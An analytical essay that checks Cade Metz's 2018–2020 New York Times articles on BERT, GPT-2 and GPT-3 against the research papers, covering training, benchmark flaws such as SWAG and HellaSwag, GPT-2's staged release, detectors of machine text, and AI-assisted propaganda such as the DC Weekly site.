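# Cade Metz's New York Times reporting on language models, from BERT to GPT-3 (2018–2020)

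## The articles and how they explain a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts words. It uses a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by having the network guess missing or next words in a large amount of human writing. Most people first encountered a language model through ChatGPT, which the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI released in November 2022. Between November 2018 and November 2020, the New York Times technology correspondent Cade Metz wrote about BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, the best-known language models of those years.

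Metz joined the Times in 2017 after about six years at Wired. He studied English and took courses in mathematics and programming on the side, according to Duke University's *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent* (2021). When the Times announced his hiring to colleagues, it wrote that he "reads technical papers for fun — and understands them" (reprinted in Roush, *NY Times hires Metz to cover emerging tech*). So it seems fair to judge his explanations against the papers.

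Metz's readers knew language software mostly through Siri and Alexa, which took short spoken commands, and perhaps through a Gmail feature that had just begun to suggest the ends of sentences. He assumed they knew little more than this, and explained neural networks from scratch in article after article.

Metz began with BERT, a language model from Google, in *Finally, A Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence* (2018). The following June, Metz and Blumenthal (2019) asked readers to tell machine-written from human-written propaganda in *How A.I. Could Be Weaponized to Spread Disinformation*. *With $1 Billion From Microsoft, an A.I. Lab Wants to Mimic the Brain* (2019) is mostly about money and ambition, with a few sentences on language. Metz (2019) then reported on Aristo, a test-taking program that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle had built on BERT, and he returned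 to BERT itself in *We Teach A.I. Systems Everything, Including Our Biases* (2019).

The Times published three pieces on GPT-3 within days of each other in November 2020. The main one was a long feature, *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020). The other two were *When A.I. Falls in Love* (2020), a page of prose written by GPT-3, and *We're still smarter than computers* (2020), an interview with Metz in the paper's technology newsletter, On Tech.

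| Date | Headline | System | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2018 | Finally, a Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence | BERT | News feature |
| 7 June 2019 | How A.I. Could Be Weaponized to Spread Disinformation | GPT-2 and an Allen Institute text generator | Interactive, with Scott Blumenthal |
| 22 July 2019 | With $1 Billion From Microsoft, an A.I. Lab … | OpenAI's work in general | Business report |
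| 4 September 2019 | A Breakthrough for A.I. Technology: Passing an 8th-Grade Science Test | Aristo, built on BERT | News report |
| 11 November 2019 | We Teach A.I. Systems Everything, Including Our Biases | BERT | News feature |
| 24 November 2020 | Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue) | GPT-3 | Long feature |
| 24 November 2020 | When A.I. Falls in Love | GPT-3 | Unedited samples |
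| November 2020 (Thanksgiving week) | We're Still Smarter Than Computers | GPT-3 | Newsletter interview |

Some of these articles also appear under different titles or dates. The print edition ran the bias article as "A.I. Is Learning Everything From Us. Our Biases, Too." The Independent in London reprinted the GPT-3 love stories a week later as *What does AI think about love?* (2020). Some copies of the BERT article are dated 19 November, the date of the printed paper.

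### Predicting a word

BERT and the GPT models both learn by guessing words in sentences. Metz wrote in 2018 that OpenAI's system "learned to guess the next word in a sentence", while BERT "learned to guess missing words anywhere in a sentence." His example for BERT was "the man walked into a store and bought a ____ of milk".

This is accurate. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes software that cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 30,000, and picks 15% of them at random for prediction. It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't blank out every chosen token because the blank symbol never appears when people later use BERT. Since the network can't distinguish genuine words from replacements, it has to keep track of all of them. For each position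 it must predict, it assigns a probability to every token on the list.

Training needs a score for each guess. The score, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token:

loss = −ln p(right token)

Suppose the hidden word in the milk sentence was "carton" and the network gave it a probability of 0.5. The loss would be 0.69. At a probability of 0.1 it would be 2.30, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61. After each batch of guesses, the training program slightly changes all the adjustable numbers in directions that should lower the loss. BERT's training repeated this for a million batches.

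People don't have to label the text a language model learns from, because the text already contains the correct answers. Metz never quite makes this clear. His usual example of a neural network is a system that learns to recognise a dog, or in 2020 a cat, from thousands of photos. Such systems usually learn from photos that people have labelled by hand. Language models don't need those labels, which is a large part of why they could grow so fast.

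The word "guess" also obscures the fact that the network spreads probability across many words. "Carton" is one good answer to the milk sentence, but so are "gallon", "quart" and "bottle", and even a perfect reader would sometimes pick the wrong one. A trained network gives "gallon" a substantial probability and "sweater" almost none. Metz's accounts of BERT and GPT-3 leave probability out, though it can be explained to a general reader. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom he later quoted on GPT-3, explained language models in a 2019 essay through a joke program that picked each next word from a table "in proportion to each choice's probability."

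Devlin and colleagues tested BERT's guesses on text that the network had not trained on, and measured a perplexity of 3.23 for the largest version. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so the largest version gave the right token a probability of about 0.31 on average (a geometric average). For a version with three layers instead of 24, the same average was 0.17.

Metz left out a second exercise, in which BERT judges whether one passage followed another in the source. The omission did little harm, and most of his articles run to only 1,200 to 3,000 words. When Devlin and colleagues trained a smaller BERT without this exercise, its accuracy on one question-answering test fell from 88.4% to 84.9%, and its scores on four other tests fell by less than a point each. Metz did describe the feature that mattered more, which is that the blanks can be anywhere in the sentence. When Devlin and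 colleagues also restricted the network to the words on the left of each position, its score on a reading comprehension test dropped by another ten points.

A network that uses only the preceding words has the compensating advantage of being able to write. It predicts a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again. BERT is poorly suited to this because it needs the words on both sides of a gap. The headline about a machine that can finish your sentence therefore fits GPT better than BERT, which in that article chose from four endings on a multiple-choice test called SWAG.

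### One network, many tasks

Metz usually called these systems "universal language models". He may have taken the name from a 2018 paper by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder with that phrase in its title; he quotes both men in the BERT article. Researchers train such a model once on general text, a stage they call pretraining, and then apply it to many jobs.

Researchers applied BERT to a task by fine-tuning it. They took a copy of the pretrained network, added a small output layer for the task, and continued training on labelled examples, adjusting the numbers in the original network as well as those in the new layer. For SWAG, they paired the opening sentence with each of the four endings and trained the network to give the right pair the highest score. Pretraining the largest BERT took four days on 64 of Google's specialised chips, so Metz's "dozens of computer processors" is right. Fine-tuning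 took at most an hour on a single Google Cloud unit.

The 2018 article starts with a good description of fine-tuning, in which BERT learns to answer questions from "a bunch of questions and their answers". But the next sentence begins with "Then", and has the same BERT going on to learn which headlines mean the same thing. A source in Metz's bias article puts the idea more vividly: "You can teach one pony all the tricks." In the paper, Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for every task, so the copy that answered questions was not the one that judged film reviews. A reader of the Times would have pictured a single program learning one skill after another, which was a better description of GPT-3 two years later.

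GPT-3 could switch tasks without further training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested what they called the few-shot setting, where the user types some worked examples and an unfinished one into the input, and the network continues the pattern with no change to its adjustable numbers. The input holds 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly 10 to 100 examples.

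One of their tests shows why examples help. The model must supply the last word of a passage, but a next-word predictor has no signal that the passage must stop there, so it may choose a word that continues the sentence. The researchers therefore wrote out examples with a blank and an answer, such as "Alice went to visit her friend ____", followed by "Bob". This in effect turned the test into BERT's exercise. Accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with several, but fell to 72.5% with only one, perhaps because one is too few to show the pattern.

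Metz called this priming. In *Meet GPT-3* he wrote that a user can focus the system "on particular patterns it may have learned during its training". This wording is careful, since Brown and colleagues leave open whether the network learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it already encountered in training. His contrast with older models, which needed thousands of examples and several hours of extra training, is also about right.

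I would trust the quotation from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, rather less.

Ilya Sutskever told the Times that GPT-3 showed "a capability that no one thought possible". OpenAI had already tested GPT-2 for this capability, with poor results. GPT-2 answered 4% of a set of factual questions correctly, while GPT-3 later answered 29.9%. The GPT-3 paper, which Sutskever co-wrote, presents the model as a test of the hypothesis that a larger network would do better.

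### 175 billion parameters

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. The largest BERT had 340 million, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than 500 times as many as BERT. *Meet GPT-3* says that during training the system "identified more than 175 billion parameters — mathematical representations of patterns" in the text.

That is wrong, because the designers fix the number of parameters before training starts, when they choose the shape of the network. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each of which represents a token as a list of 12,288 numbers. In the standard design, a layer of that width has about 12 × 12,288² parameters. A third of them are for attention, which relates tokens to one another, and the rest are for the processing that follows.

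12 × 12,288² × 96 ≈ 174 billion

Most of the remaining parameters are in the table that turns tokens into numbers. Brown and colleagues chose the sizes of their eight networks before training them, and the smallest had 125 million parameters. GPT-3 has all 175 billion of its parameters before training starts, but their values are random, so it produces gibberish until training changes them.

The slip matters because "identified" suggests that GPT-3 discovered 500 times as many patterns as BERT. The number of parameters is a measure of the network's size, which OpenAI chose. Each parameter doesn't stand for a separate pattern either, because the network's behaviour comes from very many of them acting together.

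The feature also gives two figures for the training text, "nearly a trillion words" near the top and "more than a trillion" towards the end. The first is the paper's phrase for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI used as raw material. OpenAI downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed text from the archive and filtered it down to 570 gigabytes, about 410 billion tokens. It added books, Wikipedia and a collection of linked web pages, and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in all. Tokens are on average a little shorter than words, so this came to something over 200 billion words.

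"More than a trillion" could still be true of the pages OpenAI downloaded. If the unfiltered pages held as many tokens per gigabyte as the filtered ones, they contained about 30 trillion tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's "nearly a trillion". Either way, Metz's figures are for the text OpenAI collected, which was several times more than GPT-3 trained on.

His looser descriptions of the training data are less accurate. The On Tech newsletter quotes him as saying that the network scanned "essentially the whole internet", but the filter kept only about 1/80 of the download by size, and training covered less than half of what remained. The introduction to the love stories refers to "thousands of websites", which is far too few. The Aristo article says BERT learned from "thousands of Wikipedia articles", but BERT was trained on 2.5 billion words from Wikipedia. If those came from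 only thousands of articles, the average article would be longer than most novels.

Metz described what the network made of all this text as "a map of human language". The metaphor helps readers see that one product of training can serve many purposes. It also makes it less mysterious that a word predictor can write software, since the web contains code as well as prose. But it suggests that a person could read the network like a map, which nobody could do with GPT-3. The linguist Emily Bender told Metz in 2019 that even the builders of such systems "don't understand how they are behaving", and Mitchell said it was hard to work out what GPT-3 was doing.

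OpenAI also chose how much weight to give each part of the map. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of the filtered web pages. The loss rewards the network for predicting the word that somebody actually wrote, whether or not the sentence was true, whereas a map is supposed to be right about its territory.

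## BERT and Aristo: test scores as evidence of ability

In 2018 and 2019, Metz's main evidence that language models were improving was their test scores, which he usually reported alongside a human score. These tests, called benchmarks, use a fixed set of questions so that researchers can compare systems with one another or with people.

Metz opened the BERT article with a question from SWAG, a test released in August 2018. A woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the computer has to choose what she does next. The right answer is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In one of the three wrong answers, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. Metz wrote that people got more than 88% of such questions right, and the Allen Institute's own systems got about 60%. Two months later BERT, which "was not even designed to take the test", did "just as well as humans".

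For a long stretch after this, the article cites only optimists. Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, an independent laboratory in San Francisco, appears about a quarter of the way in. He expects such systems to automate or assist with some of lawyers' work, and to help in medicine. Jacob Devlin, who led the work on BERT, appears near the middle as the source for the claim that BERT can "understand" basic relationships between words. Sam Bowman of New York University is more measured and calls the technology a step towards "still-faraway goals". Sebastian Ruder, who works with Howard, calls it a "wake-up call" for researchers who thought progress had stalled, and Jeff Dean of Google looks forward to much larger systems.

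Metz gives the sceptics the last three of about 25 paragraphs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a long-standing critic of neural networks, says the systems are far from "truly understanding running prose". Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute, says machines still lack a person's common sense, but he grants that BERT passed his laboratory's test and ends by speaking of "explosive progress".

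### How BERT compared with people

Metz's figures are right, apart from some rounding. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) gave 100 of the questions to five crowd workers, and the majority answer was correct 88% of the time. Single workers scored 82.8%. The one "expert", the paper's first author, scored 85%. The best computer system scored 59.2%. Devlin and colleagues reported 86.3% for BERT, above the expert's score and below the crowd workers' majority score.

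With only 100 questions, a 95% confidence interval for the panel's score runs from about 80% to 93%, so the results don't show whether BERT was slightly better or slightly worse than five people voting. "Just as well as humans" is a fair summary of the results.

The remark about design is more misleading. Google didn't build BERT for SWAG, but Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned it on SWAG's 73,000 training questions, going through them three times, before testing it. BERT's general training had also included a similar task, judging whether one passage followed another. Metz explained ten paragraphs later that BERT learns from questions and answers that researchers supply. He didn't connect this with the piano question, so most readers would have assumed that BERT was tested without training on similar questions.

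BERT's results across many different tests were better evidence of its ability than its SWAG score. Devlin and colleagues reported record results on eleven tasks. Psychologists infer a hidden trait from patterns across several tests, and in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* the researcher Koyejo urges the AI field to do the same. But the comparison with people again depended on the test. Metz mentions a reading comprehension test without giving a score. On the test's first version, where the passage always contains the answer, a single BERT network scored 91.8 and people 91.2, based on how closely the words of their answers matched the correct ones. On the second version, which adds questions that the passage doesn't answer, BERT scored 83.1 and people 89.5.

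### Endings without a beginning

In May 2019 several of SWAG's creators published a harder test in a paper subtitled "Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?" *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) quotes the Times headline on its first page and cites Metz's article in a footnote. They answered no, based mostly on an analysis of SWAG.

The researchers first varied the number of training questions. With only 64, BERT beat the best older system, which had needed all 73,000 to reach 59%. But BERT needed more than 16,000 to approach human level. A person can answer the piano question without any training on SWAG, so the researchers suspected that BERT was learning something about the test from the training questions.

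They then removed the opening sentence from each question, leaving BERT with only the four endings. After training on questions in this form, it still got 74.8% right, compared with 86.7% when the openings were included. When the researchers also shuffled the words within each ending, BERT got 60.4%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A person had written the right ending and a machine the three wrong ones, so BERT could get most of its score by learning to recognise machine writing.

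This is strong evidence against the test. It is slightly weaker evidence against BERT, because the researchers trained a new copy of the network for each condition. The copy that saw only endings had to rely on clues of style and plausibility, and we can't tell from its score how often the ordinary copy relied on the same clues. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2019), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, ran a similar comparison and got 70.0% without the opening and 80.9% with it. They drew what seems about the right conclusion, that SWAG may be a poor test of common sense but that the extra 10.9 points showed some "understanding" of the situation.

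The designers of SWAG had tried hard to prevent this. They knew that when people write wrong answers for a test they leave accidental clues, so they had a language model write the wrong endings and then removed the obvious fakes. They called the procedure adversarial filtering, and it works like this:

1. For each opening, a language model writes a large pool of wrong endings (1,023 in SWAG). The question starts with a handful of them.
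2. The researchers split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. On the training part they train a classifier, a program that gives each ending a score *f* for how human it looks.
3. On the test part, they look for wrong endings that are too easy. Ending *j* is easy if *f*(human ending) > *f*(*j*). They replace up to two easy endings per question with others from the pool, choosing an ending *k* for which *f*(*k*) > *f*(*j*).
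4. They make a new random split, train a new classifier and repeat, until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
5. Crowd workers read the surviving endings and weed out those that are gibberish or that would make a good answer.

In SWAG this lowered the classifiers' accuracy from about 60% to nearly 25%. But the classifiers were simple and looked at surface features such as length and common words, and BERT could detect patterns that they missed. The 2018 paper had warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain", and its best system scored about 43% when given only the endings. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because the language model used for SWAG produced text too poor to pass for human writing. BERT's accuracy fell below 30% when the endings came from OpenAI's first GPT.

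HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and the how-to website WikiHow. The passages are longer than SWAG's, which gives GPT more room to produce nonsense. People got 95.6% of the questions right, while BERT got 47.3%, even after fine-tuning on HellaSwag's own training questions. In one question, a man explains how to sharpen a knife on a stone, and BERT assigned nearly all its probability to an ending in which he uses the knife to smooth the stone.

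The researchers chose the questions to produce a gap between these two scores. They picked wrong endings that BERT tended to choose, then kept the questions on which people agreed most, so a BERT score of 47% doesn't mean that BERT had half a person's common sense. The score also depended on which model was used for the filtering. When it was a BERT a third of the size, the large BERT got 63% on the WikiHow questions. Still, 63% is far below human level, and other systems that had no part in the filtering did even worse than BERT. A copy of BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, although the task is the same. If the SWAG score had measured a general ability to predict what happens next, the HellaSwag score should have been higher.

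Metz has a reasonable defence. Nobody had published these experiments in November 2018, editors usually write a newspaper's headlines, and his last three paragraphs contain the warning that a reader of *HellaSwag* would want. Marcus points out there that researchers tend to choose tasks on which they can make progress. So the objection applies mainly to the headline and the opening. But it still has some force, because Marcus and Etzioni question how much BERT understands, and neither questions the test. Etzioni says outright that BERT passed it. A reader who got to the end learned that passing a common-sense test isn't the same as having common sense, but had no way of knowing that a program could get most of this one right without reading the questions.

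### Aristo and the science exam

The September 2019 article on Aristo is based on a better test. Metz begins with a contest four years earlier, in which more than 700 computer scientists competed for $80,000 by building programs to pass an eighth-grade science exam, for pupils of about 13 or 14. No entry scored above 60%. The Allen Institute's Aristo had now answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and more than 80% on an exam for the last year of school. MIT Technology Review had earlier reported that Aristo scored 63% on the same type of question, so the gain wasn't just due to weak entrants in the contest.

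*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports Aristo's exact score as 91.6% on 119 questions, or 109 right answers. Examiners had written these questions for schoolchildren, with no language model involved. When the researchers trained a version of the system on the answer options alone, it got 38%, not far above guessing and far below BERT's 74.8% on SWAG. Aristo averaged 93.3% on three recent exams that weren't available when the project started. When the researchers increased the options per question from four to eight, choosing the extra ones to fool Aristo, its scores dropped by only about ten points.

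Metz wrote that Aristo "passed the test with room to spare". A few paragraphs later, he added that it could answer only multiple-choice questions and that the Allen Institute had removed every question with a picture or diagram. He did not say how much of the exam was left. According to Clark and colleagues, multiple-choice questions without diagrams make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. If all questions counted equally and Aristo scored zero on the rest, its 91.6% on those questions would come to about 23% of the whole exam, below New York's passing standard of 65%, which includes laboratory work.

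It is also unclear what Aristo's right answers show. One of Metz's examples asks what would most likely reduce the number of squirrels in an area, and the answer is an increase in forest fires. He wrote that this "required logic", which is true of a child working it out, but Aristo first searches a body of text for relevant sentences. Its strongest components, which are versions of BERT, then score each option together with the question and any sentences found. Clark and colleagues say they don't claim that Aristo answers as a person would. In 17 of a sample of 30 wrong answers, the search had found nothing to support the right option. Another question in the sample asked "about how long" the Moon takes to go round the Earth. The search had found several sentences giving 27.3 days, but Aristo chose 365 days over 30.

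A later version of their paper tests some of the skills separately, without extra training for them. Given short descriptions of four people and asked which of them is not tall, Aristo was right 94% of the time. It got 98% when it had to combine two properties, and 80% with five. On questions such as how many objects Daniel is holding after he picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk, it was right 6% of the time, worse than guessing, mostly because it kept answering "three". Training on such questions would have fixed this almost completely. So Aristo could do more than match sentences, but it couldn't keep count of what someone was holding, which any child who sits the exam can do. The exam score didn't show this because the examiners had no reason to test it.

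Metz cautions readers sooner here than in the BERT article, saying in the fifth paragraph that many scientists think machines are a long way from mastering language. Around the middle, Jingjing Liu, a Microsoft researcher, says that "we can't compare this technology to real human students". The article ends with Liu, whose team had tried to build a system for the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for American graduate schools. She says the language section was doable, but the mathematics "was far too challenging."

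### What became of the yardsticks

Zellers and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a machine would need a billion hours of training on a good graphics chip, more than 100,000 years, to reach human level on HellaSwag. They assumed that neither algorithms nor computers would improve. Both improved, and a year later Brown and colleagues reported a score of 79.3% for GPT-3, which was given only a few examples in its input. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports about 92% for Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters.

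The same researchers then removed the questions from HellaSwag, as the HellaSwag paper had done with SWAG, and Qwen still got about 70% right. Across all their tests, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the question was removed. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check all 10,042 questions in the public set normally used for testing, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of human readers. It found grammar or spelling mistakes in 30.9% of the questions and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong answers. One wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. About 8% of the questions had more than one acceptable answer.

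Some of this was intentional. HellaSwag's wrong endings were meant to be ridiculous to people but convincing to the models of 2019, and a better model also rejects them. Recognizing that an ending makes no sense takes some knowledge of language and the world, but it's a different skill from working out what follows from a particular situation, and the score mixes the two. Repairing such a test is laborious. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 1,600 questions in several ways, and more than half of the 24,260 rewritten questions had to be thrown out.

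Liu's remark about mathematics was fair when she made it. Clark and colleagues describe a 2017 system that correctly answered 43% of one limited class of algebra questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems are far harder than any in a graduate entrance exam. The best score was about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025.

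More recent evidence of ability comes from mathematics and doesn't depend on a benchmark. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, along with a version that a computer can check line by line. Because the problem was open, there was no answer key for the models to have seen in training, and there were no wrong options to rule out.

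## Disinformation and bias: the harms he reported

Metz's 2018 article on BERT includes a short warning about misuse from Jeremy Howard, who told him that the new research could lead to more convincing bots on services such as Twitter. In June 2019, Metz and Scott Blumenthal published an interactive article devoted to the subject.

Metz and Blumenthal opened with a 2017 Russian campaign against the White Helmets, aid volunteers in Syria. They wrote that the campaign's false stories were convincing, but that the organisation behind them gave itself away by repeating the same text on many fake news sites. A language model could instead produce "huge amounts of subtly different messages". They then asked readers to guess which of two false accusations against the group was machine-generated. The one from the real campaign was that the group trafficked in organs and children, and the machine-generated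 one was that it had secretly filmed an execution in Aleppo.

This danger is plausible because a machine only has to word the same message differently each time, not write better than a paid propagandist. A language model can do this easily because the software usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the network's probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt soon diverge.

OpenAI and the Allen Institute let Metz and Blumenthal try their prototypes. They ran four prompts through each system five times, producing 40 texts. They name only the laboratories, but the systems were GPT-2 and Grover. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington had built Grover to write a whole fake news article from a headline.

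They wrote that the results "ranged from nonsensical to moderately believable" but gave no counts, so it is unclear how many of the 40 might have fooled anyone. A repost of the interactive preserves one of Grover's texts, an attack on the Democrats over immigration. It sounds like an angry partisan column but soon stops making sense. In it, Republican governors undertake "immigration swarms" to keep immigrants out, and "Voters will buy those votes".

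That summer Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested GPT-2's writing on the public, in a study that Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They had it write 20 continuations of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and chose the three most convincing. Each of 500 people read one of these or the real article. Between 58% and 72% found the machine versions credible, compared with 83% for the original. But everyone first read two genuine paragraphs from the Times, which must have helped GPT-2. Kreps and McCain included them because they expected that in a real campaign a person would write the opening lie and the machine would write only the rest.

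### "Too dangerous" to release

Metz doesn't seem to have covered GPT-2's launch in February 2019. In the June interactive, he and Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI's researchers "theatrically said it was too dangerous to be released" and that other researchers rolled their eyes.

Metz and Blumenthal reported the decision correctly but made OpenAI sound surer than it was. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model, cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news, impersonation and spam. It calls the decision an experiment and adds that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It doesn't use the words "too dangerous", which The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* attributes to "a flurry of media coverage". Metz and Blumenthal also wrote that OpenAI considered the threat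 "imminent", although Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher they quote, was talking about "a few years from now".

"Theatrically" expresses a fair opinion that others shared. That February, the digital rights group EFF complained about "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

More seriously, the interactive omits that OpenAI was already releasing GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February and one with 355 million in May, a month before the article. A version with 774 million followed in August, and the full version with 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI paused between releases to give researchers time to look for misuse.

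Metz and Blumenthal contrasted this with the view of the Allen Institute's Yejin Choi, who worked on Grover and said that laboratories must release such tools so that others can learn to identify their output. Manohar Paluri of Facebook agreed: "If you have the generative model, you have the ability to fight it." In practice, OpenAI and the Allen Institute ended up with similar policies. Rowan Zellers, the first author of the SWAG paper, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that his team had published the smaller versions but shared the largest only with the more than 30 research teams that applied. Oren Etzioni, the Allen Institute's head, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

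The two sides' real disagreement was about how dangerous the models were. Zellers thought that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could write news as well as people do, and that a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. The largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build something bigger anyway.

Paluri's argument had some evidence behind it. According to *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), the best other programs could tell Grover's articles from real news 73% of the time, and Grover itself could do so 92% of the time. By November, OpenAI had a program that caught about 95% of GPT-2's writing. These figures sound high, but in August OpenAI had put the accuracy a working detector would need at 99.9% or more. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that one article in 100 comes from a machine, and that a detector is right 95% of the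 time about both kinds. The share of flagged articles that really come from a machine is then:

(0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 99) ≈ 0.16

Five out of six accusations would be false. At 99.9% accuracy the share rises to about 0.91.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Six months later, Brown and colleagues reported that they had monitored forums where people discuss fraud and misinformation. They found a burst of discussion after GPT-2's release, fewer experiments since, and no successful misuse. The discussion coincided with media coverage of language models.

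It's hard to credit the staged release with this. The threat analysts OpenAI consulted thought language models might not be worth a propagandist's money, because nobody had shown they were much better than existing methods.

### Porr's blog and the readers who couldn't tell

Metz returned to the worry in *Meet GPT-3*. In July 2020, Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, posted several blog entries written by GPT-3. The New York Times reported that the entries had 26,000 readers and that only a few suspected a machine had written them. One entry, on getting more done by thinking less, reached the top of Hacker News, a site where programmers vote on links.

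Sixty readers subscribed, or about one in 430. Without a similar blog by a person for comparison, we can't tell whether that is a good result. Later in the article, Metz told readers that Porr had written the headline and the first few sentences, chosen the photo, and cut some of the weaker sentences. Porr didn't think GPT-3 was an enormous threat in the short term, because it needed so much help.

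Brown and colleagues ran more controlled tests. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each, after showing it three real articles as examples. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best. About 80 Americans then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When a deliberately bad model wrote the articles, they were right 86% of the time, so they were paying attention. The result for GPT-3 was no different with articles of about 500 words.

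Independent researchers found much the same. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 people to judge whether a person or a machine had written stories, local news and recipes. Accuracy was 57.9% for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3. The judges looked mostly at spelling, grammar and style, where GPT-3 is strong, and some cited the same feature for opposite answers. A short training session raised accuracy to 55% at most.

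This doesn't mean the texts were equally good. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), crowd workers marked errors in news passages, and at its best settings GPT-3 seemed to make about as many as human journalists. The researchers then checked a sample of the marks and estimated that 48% of those on GPT-3's text were real errors, compared with 9% of those on the human text. If the totals were about equal, GPT-3 made roughly five times as many real errors. A careful editor would have recognized Porr's posts as machine-written more often than his readers did, but people don't read blogs as closely as an editor would.

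Metz was therefore right that GPT-3 pointed to a future in which we are less sure what is real. He is less convincing about when this becomes a threat. He wrote that such a tool becomes "truly dangerous only if" it can produce large amounts of convincing disinformation "entirely on its own", beyond what a hired team can do. But a propagandist can do what Porr did. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) tested this by comparing GPT-3's articles with articles from real influence campaigns. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive without human help, and they could be as persuasive as the originals when a person edited the prompt or threw out the weaker ones.

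Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had reached a similar view in a 2021 report. Its researchers concluded that no autonomous system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran the 2016 election disinformation campaign. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*, they were more worried about experienced operators using a model to try many versions of a message and keep whatever works. Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote the report, thought platforms should target the fake accounts because the text would be hard to identify.

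### What a propaganda site did with GPT-3

The best test of the 2019 warning so far is a website called DC Weekly. It looked like an American news outlet, with invented journalists, but belonged to a Russian influence operation. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected the 22,889 articles it posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied its articles word for word from other outlets, sometimes replacing the outlet's name with its own. From that day, it used a language model to rewrite them. One article included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Models often misidentify their own version, so the site may have used a later one.

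As Metz and Blumenthal had predicted, the rewriting removed the clue that had exposed the White Helmets campaign. Searches for phrases from the new articles found no matches. But the researchers could still match many articles to their sources by the facts, quotations and pictures. The operators had also failed to delete some of the model's notes, including one explaining that an article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government".

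Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Some of that increase probably had other causes, because copying and pasting already took very little effort, and the researchers can't rule out other changes at the site. But besides writing, the model scored possible source articles for importance and let the site draw on Russian-language state media and on mainstream American news that lacked the desired slant.

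At its height, the Internet Research Agency needed 400 staff to publish almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025). DC Weekly averaged about 650 a week over the eight months. Its articles were rewritten or stolen news, which is much easier to produce than the agency's fake personas and online conversations.

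Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' claims. The older articles moved them slightly more, but the difference could have been chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators therefore gained by producing more text without losing quality, but this was less than the "bizarre" level of pollution that Radford had feared.

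The rewritten news served mostly to make the site look genuine while the operation planted more than a dozen invented stories, including one about President Zelensky of Ukraine buying luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated the yacht story. Metz and Blumenthal had imagined machines writing the lies, but this operation used the machine mainly to produce the ordinary news around them.

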